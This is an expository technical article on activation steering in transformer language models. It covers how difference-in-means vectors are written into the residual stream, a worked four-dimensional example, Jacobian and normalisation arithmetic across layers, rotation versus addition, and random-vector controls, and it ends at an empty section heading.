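# Activation steering: writing a computed vector into a transformer layer and choosing where to write it

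## How a vector is written into a transformer layer

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its internal state while it runs. The weights learned in training stay the same. To get the vector, researchers usually run the model on text that shows some concept or behaviour, run it again on text that lacks it, and subtract the second set of internal states from the first. Adding the result during a later run tends to push the output towards the concept. People have used such vectors to make models more cheerful, more truthful, more or less sycophantic, and more or less likely to refuse requests. Some also use them to study what a direction inside a model represents.

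Adding the vector takes one line of arithmetic, but a model has many places where it could be added, and a vector that works in one place may do nothing or ruin the generated text in another.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one internal design. Text enters as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector, 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2. The model then carries one vector per token position. Each layer adds to this vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and all the layers' additions so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

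Each layer holds two blocks. The attention block carries information between positions: its heads, which work in parallel, take something from the streams at the current and earlier tokens and add it to the stream at the current one. The feed-forward block handles one position at a time. It consists of thousands of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to the result. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, gives the equation for a GPT-2-style layer, which in slightly different letters reads

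m = h + Attention(LN(h))

h_next = m + FeedForward(LN(m))

where h is the stream entering the layer and m the stream after attention has added its part. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the copy of the stream that a block works on to a standard size. The stream itself keeps its length, which tends to grow with depth.

Some models are arranged differently. The GPT-NeoX family, which includes the Pythia models, runs the attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel on the same input, so the feed-forward block has no m to work on. A newer design, mHC, splits the residual stream. The model in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) has four parallel streams, and anyone steering it would presumably also have to choose among them.

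After the last layer, the readout normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's direction is that token's logit, its raw score for coming next, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each feed-forward unit and attention channel and a remainder for the embeddings.

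An added vector can therefore affect the output by two routes. First, it can reach the readout directly through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that information in the stream persists until a layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some heads and units do this. Second, the vector changes the input to every later block, which changes what those blocks compute.

A researcher can also apply the readout early, for example to the stream at layer 10 of 48. This technique is called the logit lens, and the blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. On GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses (a word of the right part of speech), the middle layers often gave a fair guess at the next token, and the later layers refined it. nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of what the stream contains. *Eliciting Latent Predictions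 from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the lens unreliable on two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and hard to interpret even where it seemed to work, because a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. An odd reading from a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing there.

### The write, step by step

If h is the residual stream at the chosen place, v the steering vector and α a number that sets the strength, the write is

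h′ = h + αv

In practice it goes like this.

1. Collect two sets of examples, one that shows the concept and one that does not, as alike in other respects as possible.
2. Run the model on each example and record the residual stream at one layer, either at a single token position or averaged over several.
3. Average the recordings within each set and subtract: v = mean(concept) − mean(contrast). This is the difference in means, and it needs no training.
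4. Choose α. A negative value pushes away from the concept.
5. Attach a hook, a small function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes its computation and that may alter the result before the next part receives it. A tutorial for newcomers, *Implementing activation steering*, covers PyTorch's own hooks and two libraries that use them underneath, TransformerLens and baukit.
6. Run the model on a new prompt. Within that pass the layers before the hook do exactly what they would have done anyway, and the layers after it work on h′.

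A run with α = 0 should reproduce the unsteered model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes such a run to catch differences between the steering software and the software that produced the original responses.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, but any other differences between them, such as topic, length or style, end up in v together with the concept. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this effect in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, using ten concepts and a skewed training set in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. They computed the vector with a close variant of the difference in means that subtracts the average of all classes. The vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it was mostly a topic vector, and its steering score fell to 0.306, from 0.565 with balanced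 data. Projecting the vector onto directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do raised the score to 0.543 without any topic labels.

The choice of position in step 2 also matters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) held the write fixed and changed only the source of the recordings, and steering success changed substantially across three models. Vectors recorded when the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour were stronger than those recorded from text that merely contained it.

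### A worked example in four dimensions

Suppose a model's residual stream has only four numbers and its vocabulary two words, "wonderful" and "awful". All the figures here are invented. At one layer, at the last token, three cheerful sentences give the activations

(4, 2, 0, 3), (2, 1, 1, 5), (3, 3, −1, 4), with mean (3, 2, 0, 4)

and three gloomy ones give

(1, 3, 2, 4), (0, 1, 3, 5), (2, 2, 1, 3), with mean (1, 2, 2, 4).

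The difference in means is v = (2, 0, −2, 0). The second and fourth coordinates vary from sentence to sentence, but their averages are the same in both groups, so they are zero in v.

Suppose a new prompt, "The film was", produces the state h = (1, 1, 3, 5) at the same layer. In this example, normalisation divides the state by the root mean square of its four numbers, which is √(36/4) = 3. The unembedding direction is (2, 1, −1, 0) for "wonderful" and (−1, 0, 2, 0) for "awful". If nothing is written and later layers leave the state unchanged, the logits are (2 + 1 − 3)/3 = 0 for "wonderful" and (−1 + 6)/3 = 1.67 for "awful". A softmax over these two logits gives "wonderful" a probability of 16%.

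With α = 1, the state becomes h′ = (3, 1, 1, 5). Its root mean square is again 3, the logits become 2 and −0.33, and the probability of "wonderful" rises to 91%.

A real model has layers after the write, so the example now adds one feed-forward unit. The unit takes the dot product of the normalised stream with (3, 0, −3, 0) and, if the result is positive, adds that multiple of (1, 0, 0, −1) to the stream. On the original state the result is 3 × 1/3 − 3 × 1 = −2, so the unit adds nothing. On the steered state it is 3 × 1 − 3 × 1/3 = 2, so the unit adds (2, 0, 0, −2).

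| Run | State at the readout | Logit "wonderful" | Logit "awful" | Probability of "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No write | (1, 1, 3, 5) | 0.00 | 1.67 | 16% |
| Write, later unit disconnected | (3, 1, 1, 5) | 2.00 | −0.33 | 91% |
| Write, later unit connected | (5, 1, 1, 3) | 3.33 | −1.00 | 99% |

The logit lens would also show 91% immediately after the write, at the same layer. The rest of the rise comes from later layers responding to their changed input. In this toy example, that response adds to the effect of the write. A unit with the opposite sign on its output would have worked against the write, and inspecting v alone would not have revealed this.

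### Where the method came from

The additive write took its present form in 2023, when Turner, Thiergart and colleagues named it activation addition in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They built each vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" for sentiment. They padded the two prompts to the same number of tokens, ran both, and subtracted the activations at one layer position by position. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient, usually below 15, and added it to the residual stream at a chosen position in the user's prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model wrote about how beautiful the reader was. The method needs only two forward passes per vector, whereas earlier researchers had run a new gradient descent search for each one.

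A vector computed from one pair of prompts is noisy, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the activation differences from hundreds of pairs. (Later papers mostly cite the conference version, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), whose first author is the same person under another surname.) Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one that matched the behaviour and one that matched its opposite. They recorded the activation at the answer letter. Because the two versions differ in a single token, subtracting one activation from the other removes nearly everything else. They then added the vector at every position after the user's prompt in Meta's Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and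 corrigibility (accepting correction by an operator). Large multipliers made the text worse, so they kept to a modest range.

Contrastive activation addition is old by the field's standards, but its recipe is still the default. Raj (2026) builds an evaluation on it in *How Far Can You Steer?*, and Xenos and colleagues use it as a baseline, which their own method beats in all twelve combinations of model and task they tried.

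### Prompting, fine-tuning and weight editing

Prompting changes the tokens that enter the model, so it can produce only internal states that the model reaches from some text. Writing a vector into a layer can produce states that perhaps no text would. Turner and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect more from steering than from prompting. In their example, a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might never respond to a prompt with prose that is both eloquent and mathematical.

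On AxBench, a benchmark of steering towards open-ended concepts, Xenos and colleagues found that a plain instruction in the prompt beat every steering method on all three of their models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction scored 0.97 out of 2, against 0.78 for their best vector. Computation gives little reason to prefer either method, since *On representation steering* estimates that a 400-token steering prompt adds 0.24% to the computation at a context of 4,096 tokens. Prompting and steering can work better together. In the larger Llama 2 model, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of the corrigible answer at 0.57 with neither method, 0.79 with a system prompt that asked for the behaviour, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. For sycophancy, the vector did not help, and the probability fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

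Fine-tuning trains the model further, so the changes to its weights last until someone changes them again. It also needs backward passes, which take more compute than forward passes. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two GPUs to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, and under five minutes on one GPU to compute a vector. One recent method uses steering to produce the training signal. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) steer a frozen copy of a reasoning model using the contrast between its quick correct solutions and all its other attempts, then train the model to match the steered copy's predictions. The trained model then runs without steering, and on one 8-billion-parameter model, mean accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 67.6% to 71.9%.

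Weight editing is the method most similar to activation steering. It changes a particular matrix or unit so that a particular input produces a new output. Oskin, for instance, stores a new association in one spare feed-forward unit, with a key that determines when the unit activates and a value that it then adds to the residual stream. A steering vector has no key, so it is added regardless of what the stream contains. The two methods overlap, though, because adding a constant vector at every position has the same effect as changing a bias term, which is why Turner and colleagues speak of "virtual bias terms".

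### Choosing the site and the strength together

The place of a write, its intervention site, has three coordinates: the layer, the component within the layer, and the token positions.

The same layer number in two papers can refer to places one layer apart. Turner and colleagues add their vector to the input of layer l, while Raj's formulas refer to the stream after block ℓ. Most methods write to a single layer. *CircuitSteer* (2026) writes to several at once, in case later layers would otherwise undo the steering.

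The vector is usually written into the residual stream, but *Implementing activation steering* points out that it can be written into almost any module. Some methods shift only selected attention heads.

Papers differ most in which token positions they write to. *From Behavior to Mechanism* writes at every token, contrastive activation addition writes only after the user's prompt, and *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) writes only at the last token of the prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares writing on the response alone with writing on both the question and the response. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) writes to the tokens that encode part of an image, and only while the model processes the prompt. The change still affects generation because the model caches the attention keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, and each new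 token attends to the altered entries.

Strength and site have to be chosen together, because the effect of a given α depends on how long the stream is at that site. If the prompt's state in the toy model is made ten times longer, (10, 10, 30, 50), normalisation divides out the extra length and the unsteered output is still 16%. But the same write at α = 1 now raises "wonderful" only to 22%, and the later unit stays inactive. Strengths at different sites should therefore be compared using the relative strength, |α|‖v‖/‖h‖, which is the length of the push divided by the typical length of the stream. In the toy model, it fell from 0.47 to 0.047.

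Raj reports this ratio beside every raw coefficient, using the average length of the stream at that layer. Lu and colleagues build it into the write by multiplying a unit-length vector by α and by the length of the current token's own state, so the absolute push differs from token to token. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) argues for using the difference in means itself as one unit of α. In the vision-language model it steers, the stream at layers 22 to 24 has an average length of about 244 to 391, while the difference in means has a length of 33 to 59. Setting one unit to the full length of the stream would have made the push about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, which was expected to produce degenerate text. Either convention works if the paper gives both lengths.

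Comparing layers at the same raw coefficient can make a layer look like a bad place to steer when the write there was just too strong. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) applied one fixed grid of coefficients, scaled by the norm of the residual stream, at different depths of a 2-billion-parameter model. The norm was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, so the same grid pushed two and a half times as hard at layer 24. Coherence collapsed there, and the paper attributes the collapse to the extra force.

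## What the arithmetic of the residual stream predicts

A transformer layer adds to the residual stream and leaves what was there in place. For small writes, this alone is enough to work out how a steering vector changes the model's output and why the same vector at the same strength has different effects at different depths.

### From a write to a change in the logits

Let h(l) be the stream entering layer l, and let F stand for everything that layer's attention and feed-forward blocks add to it:

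h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Now change h(l) by a small vector δ. The first term on the right changes by δ. The second changes by roughly F′δ, where F′ is the matrix of derivatives of F: its entry in row i and column j gives the change in output number i per unit of change in input number j. The layer therefore turns δ into

(I + F′)δ = Jδ

I is the identity matrix, which returns any vector as it was, and it comes from the residual connection. The sum J = I + F′ is the layer's Jacobian. Each later layer does the same to the change it receives, so a write αv at layer l produces

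Δlogits ≈ α · W N J(L−1) … J(l+1) J(l) · v

The symbols, from right to left:

- v is the steering vector and J(l) the Jacobian of the first layer that receives it.
- J(L−1) is the Jacobian of the last layer. L is the number of layers, counted from zero.
- N is the Jacobian of the final normalisation.
- W is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token in the vocabulary.
- α is the strength.

Everything between α and v is the downstream Jacobian. The notation omits token positions. Attention lets a write at one token change the streams of later tokens, so the full matrix has a block for each pair of an earlier and a later position.

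To first order, steering changes a token's logit by α times the dot product of v with that token's row of the downstream Jacobian. A vector along the row raises the logit fastest. Adding anything at right angles to the row makes no difference to this order, so many different vectors have the same effect on that logit. The Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic, uses nearly the same directions as these rows. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the lens averages the Jacobian over many prompts and positions and carries each token's unembedding vector back through the average to an earlier layer.

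All this holds only for small writes. The neglected terms grow with the square of the write's length, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes for a write that passes through normalisation and a feed-forward block. In the toy model with four numbers in its stream, the formula predicts a probability of 90% for "wonderful" at α = 1. The actual probability is 91% with the later unit disconnected and 99% with it connected. The formula misses the unit's effect because the unit starts to respond only when α passes 0.5, so its derivative at α = 0 is zero and it contributes nothing to the Jacobian.

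Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give an expression that holds at any strength:

logits(α) = W · LN(h(l) + αv + R(α))

R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add during the steered run. The difference R(α) − R(0) is the downstream response, the part of the change that those layers contribute. Because every block normalises its input, R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes, while αv keeps growing. If the write covers every token position, a large enough α therefore makes the output independent of the prompt. In the toy model, the two logits approach 4.24 and −4.24 for any sentence. In real models, at α = 200, a vector for joy pushed words such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" to the top of the next-token list.

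Small writes do little damage to a model's predictions. In an idealised model that has learned its training data perfectly, prediction error is at its minimum, so a write of small strength α has no first-order effect on the error and raises it in proportion to α². Halving α then halves the change in the logits but cuts the increase in error to a quarter. In real models, measured on a million tokens of web text, the error was also U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large strengths.

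### What later layers do to the write

Multiplying out the Jacobians of two layers, with block terms A and then B, gives

(I + B)(I + A) = I + A + B + BA

The I term carries the added vector through both layers unchanged. A is the first layer's response to the vector, B is the second layer's response to it, and BA is the second layer's response to the first layer's response. With 32 layers, the product expands to 2³² terms, more than four billion, and only the I term leaves the original vector unchanged.

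The other terms can point in any direction. Some reinforce the written vector, some turn it into a different direction that later layers use, and some cancel it. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) computed exact Jacobians for each part of a layer and found that attention and the feed-forward block expand perturbations, while normalisation and the residual connection limit the expansion.

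Most evidence for cancellation comes from experiments that remove something. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) discusses the Hydra effect, in which disabling an attention layer caused later layers to change their behaviour and partly make up for the loss. The paper also derives a first-order formula for a similar interaction within one layer, where changing an attention head's output alters what the following feed-forward block computes. Removal experiments don't establish whether later layers also compensate for something a researcher has added. The formula containing A and B allows this, because either could map v to a multiple of −v, but it gives no reason to expect it for a particular vector.

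### Normalisation and the growing stream

Normalisation has an effect that one can calculate without knowing any weights. Its common form, the division by the root mean square used in the toy model, is

LN(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

where d is the number of coordinates. (Learned scaling factors for each coordinate come on top and do not affect the argument.) Its Jacobian is

N = (√d/‖h‖)(I − ĥĥᵀ)

with ĥ the unit vector along h. The bracket removes any part of the write that lies along the stream itself, so lengthening the stream without turning it changes nothing the next block receives. The factor in front divides the rest by the stream's length.

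The write's effect on the next block therefore depends on the angle by which it turns the stream. If the write is perpendicular to the stream, the tangent of that angle is the relative strength, |α|‖v‖/‖h‖. For example, a perpendicular write of norm 5 turns a stream of norm 10 by about 27 degrees, but a stream of norm 100 by only about 3 degrees. Turning the longer stream by 27 degrees would require a write of norm 50.

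The norm of the residual stream does grow much larger with depth. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, measured it at the last token of their prompts in seven open models. The last two columns below apply the formula to their measurements, for an added vector of norm 5 at right angles to the stream.

| Model | Norm, first layer | Norm, last layer | Growth | Turn at first layer | Turn at last layer |
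|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.7 | 3,015.6 | 192× | 17.7° | 0.1° |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.5 | 670.2 | 90× | 33.7° | 0.4° |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 1,452.6 | 139× | 25.5° | 0.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.7 | 1,887.4 | 113× | 16.7° | 0.2° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 93.1 | 136× | 82.0° | 3.1° |
| Gemma2-2B | 89.9 | 423.9 | 5× | 3.2° | 0.7° |
| Pythia-12B | 85.8 | 585.1 | 7× | 3.3° | 0.5° |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the same vector at the same coefficient almost replaces the stream at the first layer and barely changes it at the last. Gupta and Shenk attribute the split between the two groups of models to architecture, since norm growth within the Qwen3 family does not follow model size. But even models from one developer can differ. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the norm in a 46-layer Gemma model rises from about 940 to 42,900, a factor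 of 46. There is one large drop near the end, from 29,200 to 25,100 between two neighbouring layers. The growth factor also depends on the layers compared. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth of only 4.4× in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5× in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analysed. Measuring the norm at each candidate layer is safer than assuming a smooth curve.

In a pre-norm transformer, each block normalises only its own copy of the stream, so nothing shrinks the total as blocks add to it. The growth affects the model's own updates just as it affects a steering vector. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that an update that would substantially rotate a short stream has little effect on a long one, and proposes a design in which each layer's contribution does not depend on the norm. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several other designs meant to contain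 the growth. In models that use these designs, the profile by depth could look quite different from the one in the table.

A sweep over layers at one raw coefficient is therefore largely a sweep over strengths. To avoid this, Xenos and colleagues scale the write to the current token's norm, as Lu and colleagues do, and try fractions of that norm from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) explains why the vector itself should also be scaled to unit length. Without that scaling, the size of the write depends on how far apart the two sets of examples are, which varies from model to model.

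Scaling the steering vector by each token's own norm rotates all tokens by a similar angle. Using one average norm per layer, as Raj does when reporting relative strength, rotates tokens with small norms further than tokens with large ones. The first token of a prompt can also inflate that average, because its norm is often enormous. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports a first-token norm about 14 times the typical level in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. With a 15-token prompt, including it would nearly double the average, and so the strength. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report a far larger spike in Llama-3.1-8B, 310× at layer 2. Anyone calibrating strength should leave the first token out of the average.

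### Early writes and late writes

Equal relative strength makes the first effect of a write comparable across layers, but not the whole effect, because the stream keeps growing after the write. In Qwen3-8B, a write at 10% of the stream's norm has a length of about 1 at the first layer. The identity path delivers it to the readout unchanged, but the stream's norm there is 1,453, so the write makes up less than 0.1% of it. At the last layer, a 10% write has a length of about 145 and still makes up 10% of the stream at the readout. If the early write has any visible effect, nearly all of it must come from how the later layers responded to the write.

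If the raw strength is the same at every layer, the identity path delivers the same αv from each one, and the final normalisation divides it by roughly the same number. Differences between layers then come from the downstream response, which is likely to be very strong at early layers, where the added vector is very large relative to the stream. Both conventions bias the comparison between layers, so researchers should state which one they use in a layer sweep and ideally try several strengths at each layer.

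A vector written at an early layer passes through many later layers that can use it, for instance by computing what a concept implies for the rest of the sentence. They can also rotate it, cancel it or outweigh it with their own additions. A vector written at a late layer reaches the output mostly intact, but few layers remain to process it, so it acts more like a direct adjustment to the scores of particular words.

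Measurements of single layers fit this picture. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. In Llama, the size of the block term relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth, so late layers pass on more of what they receive. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for reasoning and found that one placed at the last layer acted mostly on individual tokens. Putting the token it boosted most in front of the answer reproduced a substantial part of its accuracy gain. A late write can also be too weak at strengths that are enough at other layers. *Look Before You Steer* scaled its push by the norm, but in the 9-billion-parameter model it tested, most features at layer 36, 86% of the way through, still needed a stronger push than any it tried.

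The arithmetic gives a reason to look for the best layer in the middle of the model, but it doesn't determine which middle layer is best or guarantee that the best layer for a given concept is in the middle.

### Amplified and suppressed directions

It cannot, because the product of the Jacobians stretches some directions much more than others. Fernando and Guitchounts found that in the first five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a typical Jacobian stretched the direction it amplified most about a million times more than the one it amplified least. The ratio fell to between a hundred and a thousand in the middle layers and rose again in the late layers.

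Multiplying the layers together concentrates the effect further. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise the product by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the stretching. Out of 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 436 for a perturbation entering at the last layer and 6.7 for one entering at the first. Training seems to create this concentration, since in OLMo 3 7B the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it.

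A steering vector that overlaps with one of these few directions could have a large effect at the output even if most of its length lies elsewhere. A vector that misses them may still have an effect, but a much smaller one. Two different early vectors could also produce much the same final change if both contribute to the same amplified direction. The exact numbers call for a little caution because Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on a single token in isolation, which leaves out what attention would bring in from other tokens.

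Besides, the Jacobian depends on the prompt. A steering vector is usually the same for every prompt, so it needs a direction that works across contexts. Ostrow and colleagues split the average response to a direction into a product of three factors:

average response = a · ρτ · ρc

The first, a, is the typical size of the change at the output. The other two run from 0 to 1. The second, ρτ, is high if the change is similar at successive later tokens, and the third, ρc, is high if it is similar from one prompt to the next. A direction may produce large changes on every prompt and still have almost no average effect, because the changes point in different directions and cancel.

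For the same reason, an average Jacobian may resemble none of the Jacobians that went into it, as Ostrow and colleagues found in four open models. In a small practical test, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* wrote Jacobian-lens directions for a target word into the image tokens of a vision-language model. Computing the direction separately for each image strengthened steering where it already worked but did not fix it where it failed, so averaging cannot have been the whole problem.

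In principle, one could compute the first-order effect of any given v on later layers by multiplying it by the Jacobians on the prompts of interest, which does not require the full matrices. But steering often uses strengths at which the linear approximation breaks down, so researchers have to measure how much of a real write survives to the last layer.

### Adding or rotating

If the next block receives only the direction of the stream, steering may not need to change its length. Several recent methods rotate the stream towards the concept and keep its norm fixed. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates it within a two-dimensional plane that contains the concept direction and leaves the components outside it unchanged. It treats adding a direction and removing one as special cases of this rotation. *Selective Steering* (2026) builds on the same rotation formula.

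To compare the two kinds of write, let s be a unit vector for the concept, r the norm of the stream, and u the unit vector along the part of the stream at right angles to s. A rotation that gives the stream a cosine of γ with s is

h′ = r(γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

An additive write can reach the same direction as rotation if α is chosen separately for each token, so the two results differ only in length. For a stream that starts at right angles to s, reaching γ = 0.7 requires a write almost as long as the stream, and the result is 1.4 times as long as the original. Rotation preserves the stream's length by shrinking everything unrelated to the concept to 71% of its former size.

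*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compared such methods on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The paper first tested whether concept information lies in the direction of the activations or in their norm. Linear classifiers did about as well on activations scaled to unit length as on the originals, while classifiers given only the norm stayed near chance. For these concepts, the information is in the direction, as the advocates of rotation had assumed.

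This does not imply that the norm should be kept fixed, however. When γ was the same for every token, rotation and addition differed little at low strengths. At high strengths, rotation made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text than addition did, and it lowered their accuracy more on a general knowledge test. Aparin and Gaintseva then held the direction fixed at γ = 0.7 and made the rotated stream 20% longer. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by a factor of about 1.8, while the steering scores changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

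They suggest that a strongly steered stream needs extra length to hold both the concept and the rest of the context. A simpler possible explanation follows from the residual arithmetic. Immediately after the write, the rotated stream and the matching additive one give the next block the same input, because the block normalises both. But the rotated stream is shorter, so each later update turns it further and the downstream response to the write gets more weight. If that response is partly harmful at high strengths, a longer stream would dampen it. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, and it used only one layer per model, at 75% of the depth.

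Its results also suggest that the problems with ordinary additive steering come less from the change in norm than from turning tokens unevenly. Adding the same vector to every token and then scaling each stream back to its old length gave much the same results as adding alone. A fixed α turns tokens with short streams more than tokens with long ones, and strict control of each token's angle produced the highest steering scores, already at γ = 0.5. At moderate strengths, scaling the added vector to each token's norm gives most of the benefit of angle control with one line of code. At high strengths, it is better to set the angle and the length separately.

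## Computed vectors compared with random perturbations

Any vector that is long enough will change a model's output, even if it represents nothing. In the toy model, adding v = (2, 0, −2, 0) raised the probability of "wonderful" from 16% to 99%. The vector (0, 2, 0, −2), which has the same length and is perpendicular to v, raised it from 16% to 24%, and its negative lowered it to 14%. Before attributing a change to the content of a steering vector, a researcher needs to know what other vectors of the same length do at the same site.

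### Noise, ablation and computed writes

Adding random noise at a site shows how sensitive the model is to disturbance there. Ablation, which replaces part of the model's activations with zero or an average value, shows whether the model's output depends on that part. Writing a computed vector tests the more specific prediction that adding certain content will change the output in a certain way.

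*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) tested image classifiers separately with ablation and with noise. In the ablation test, it clamped more and more units to a fixed value and recorded how fast accuracy fell. Clamping a unit to its average activation did more damage than clamping it to zero. Because clamping covers only directions that line up with single units, the paper also added Gaussian noise to all units, scaled to each unit's normal variation.

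A site that is sensitive to noise may still be a poor place to steer, and noise sensitivity can even correlate negatively with steering effectiveness across layers. A neuron's selectivity for a concept also doesn't make it a good place to steer. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, clamping one of the neurons most selective for a concept degraded the output without producing the concept, while steering along a direction in the residual stream did produce it.

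In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used all three interventions on one problem. They trained a model to track a hidden state through a sequence of moves, then wrote a different state into a 16-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. The model computed its next step from the new state in 80% of test cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. With edits in a random subspace of the same size, it did so in about 2%. They then used ablation to trace the route the information took. In the first version, cutting a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect, but in the second, no single component accounted for more than 24%.

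### Random vectors in GPT-2-XL

The first random-vector tests of activation addition date from 2023 and used GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues took their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20 and generated a random Gaussian vector whose length matched it at each token position. With a coefficient of 1, the random vector did not change the character of the text over many runs. With a coefficient of 10, it changed the output noticeably, but the text stayed about as coherent as before. The comparison at 10 is fairer because they used that coefficient to demonstrate angry text.

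Turner and colleagues also ran dozens of prompts and measured how much each vector changed the model's next-token probabilities. The random vector changed them more than the anger vector did. The researchers took this as a sign that the anger vector has more targeted effects.

The measure they used explains how a vector with no content can score higher. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original probabilities p and the steered ones q is

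KL = Σ p log(p/q)

summed over the vocabulary. The sum takes no account of what the words mean, and common words weigh most. In another test on GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings made "bride" about five times as likely. If "bride" starts at 0.13% and all other words shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is about 0.003. Suppose instead that a meaningless push swaps the probabilities of "the" and "a", from 30% and 20% to 20% and 30%. The divergence is then 0.04, more than ten times larger, and nothing in the text has become more about weddings.

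The size of an effect is therefore poor evidence of a vector's content, and it is better to look at which tokens changed. Most of the tokens that the wedding vector raised furthest were related to weddings, while those it lowered furthest had no common theme and changed much less.

A random vector can also be made in more than one way. Turner and colleagues computed one by subtracting the model's activations on spaces from its activations on typed gibberish, and this vector did disrupt the text when its length was comparable to the anger vector's. It was computed from real activations, which Gaussian numbers do not resemble.

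### Matched controls in newer work

Raj compared contrastive vectors with three kinds of control, using 20 draws of each:

- Random vectors of the same norm test whether length alone explains the effect.
- Label-shuffled vectors come from the same examples with the labels mixed up, so they keep the statistics of real activations but lose the consistent contrast.
- Vectors matched on off-target KL divergence disturb unrelated outputs as much as the steering vector does.

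The steering vectors changed the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while all three controls had effects near zero. This is strong evidence that the vectors' effect depends on the contrast in the data. An ablation in *Angular Steering* also supports this conclusion. Rotating activations within a plane spanned by two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models.

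However, random directions are not always neutral. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from an outcome labelled SOCIAL, with 100 matched seeds per condition. At the two highest strengths it reports in detail, a single random direction lowered the SOCIAL score by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points relative to no steering, so the size of the steering effect depends on the baseline. At the weaker of these strengths, positive steering beat the random direction by 23.7 points, which implies a gain of 17.1 points over the unsteered model. Negative steering lowered the score by 17.8 points relative to the random direction and 24.4 points relative to the unsteered model. Steering had the intended effect against both baselines, but a single random direction cannot show whether the drop it caused was typical of random directions.

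A computed vector may outperform random vectors without acting through its intended concept. Shih and colleagues steered a Qwen model with a vector for turning present-tense verbs into the past tense. They divided each vector's effect by the effect of copying in the activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer. The tense vector scored 0.54 and a random vector of equal length scored 0.175, but other structured directions scored 0.61 to 0.67. In Llama, by contrast, a translation vector was specific to its task.

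*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports that, at high strength, steering with vectors for mathematical concepts made 94% of the generated words connectives such as "So" and "Therefore". Random directions never did this, so the effect was specific to computed vectors, but it did not reflect the concepts themselves. The vectors were computed by subtracting a single corpus of generic mathematics, which apparently left a shared style of derivation in them.

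### Six arms in a vision-language model

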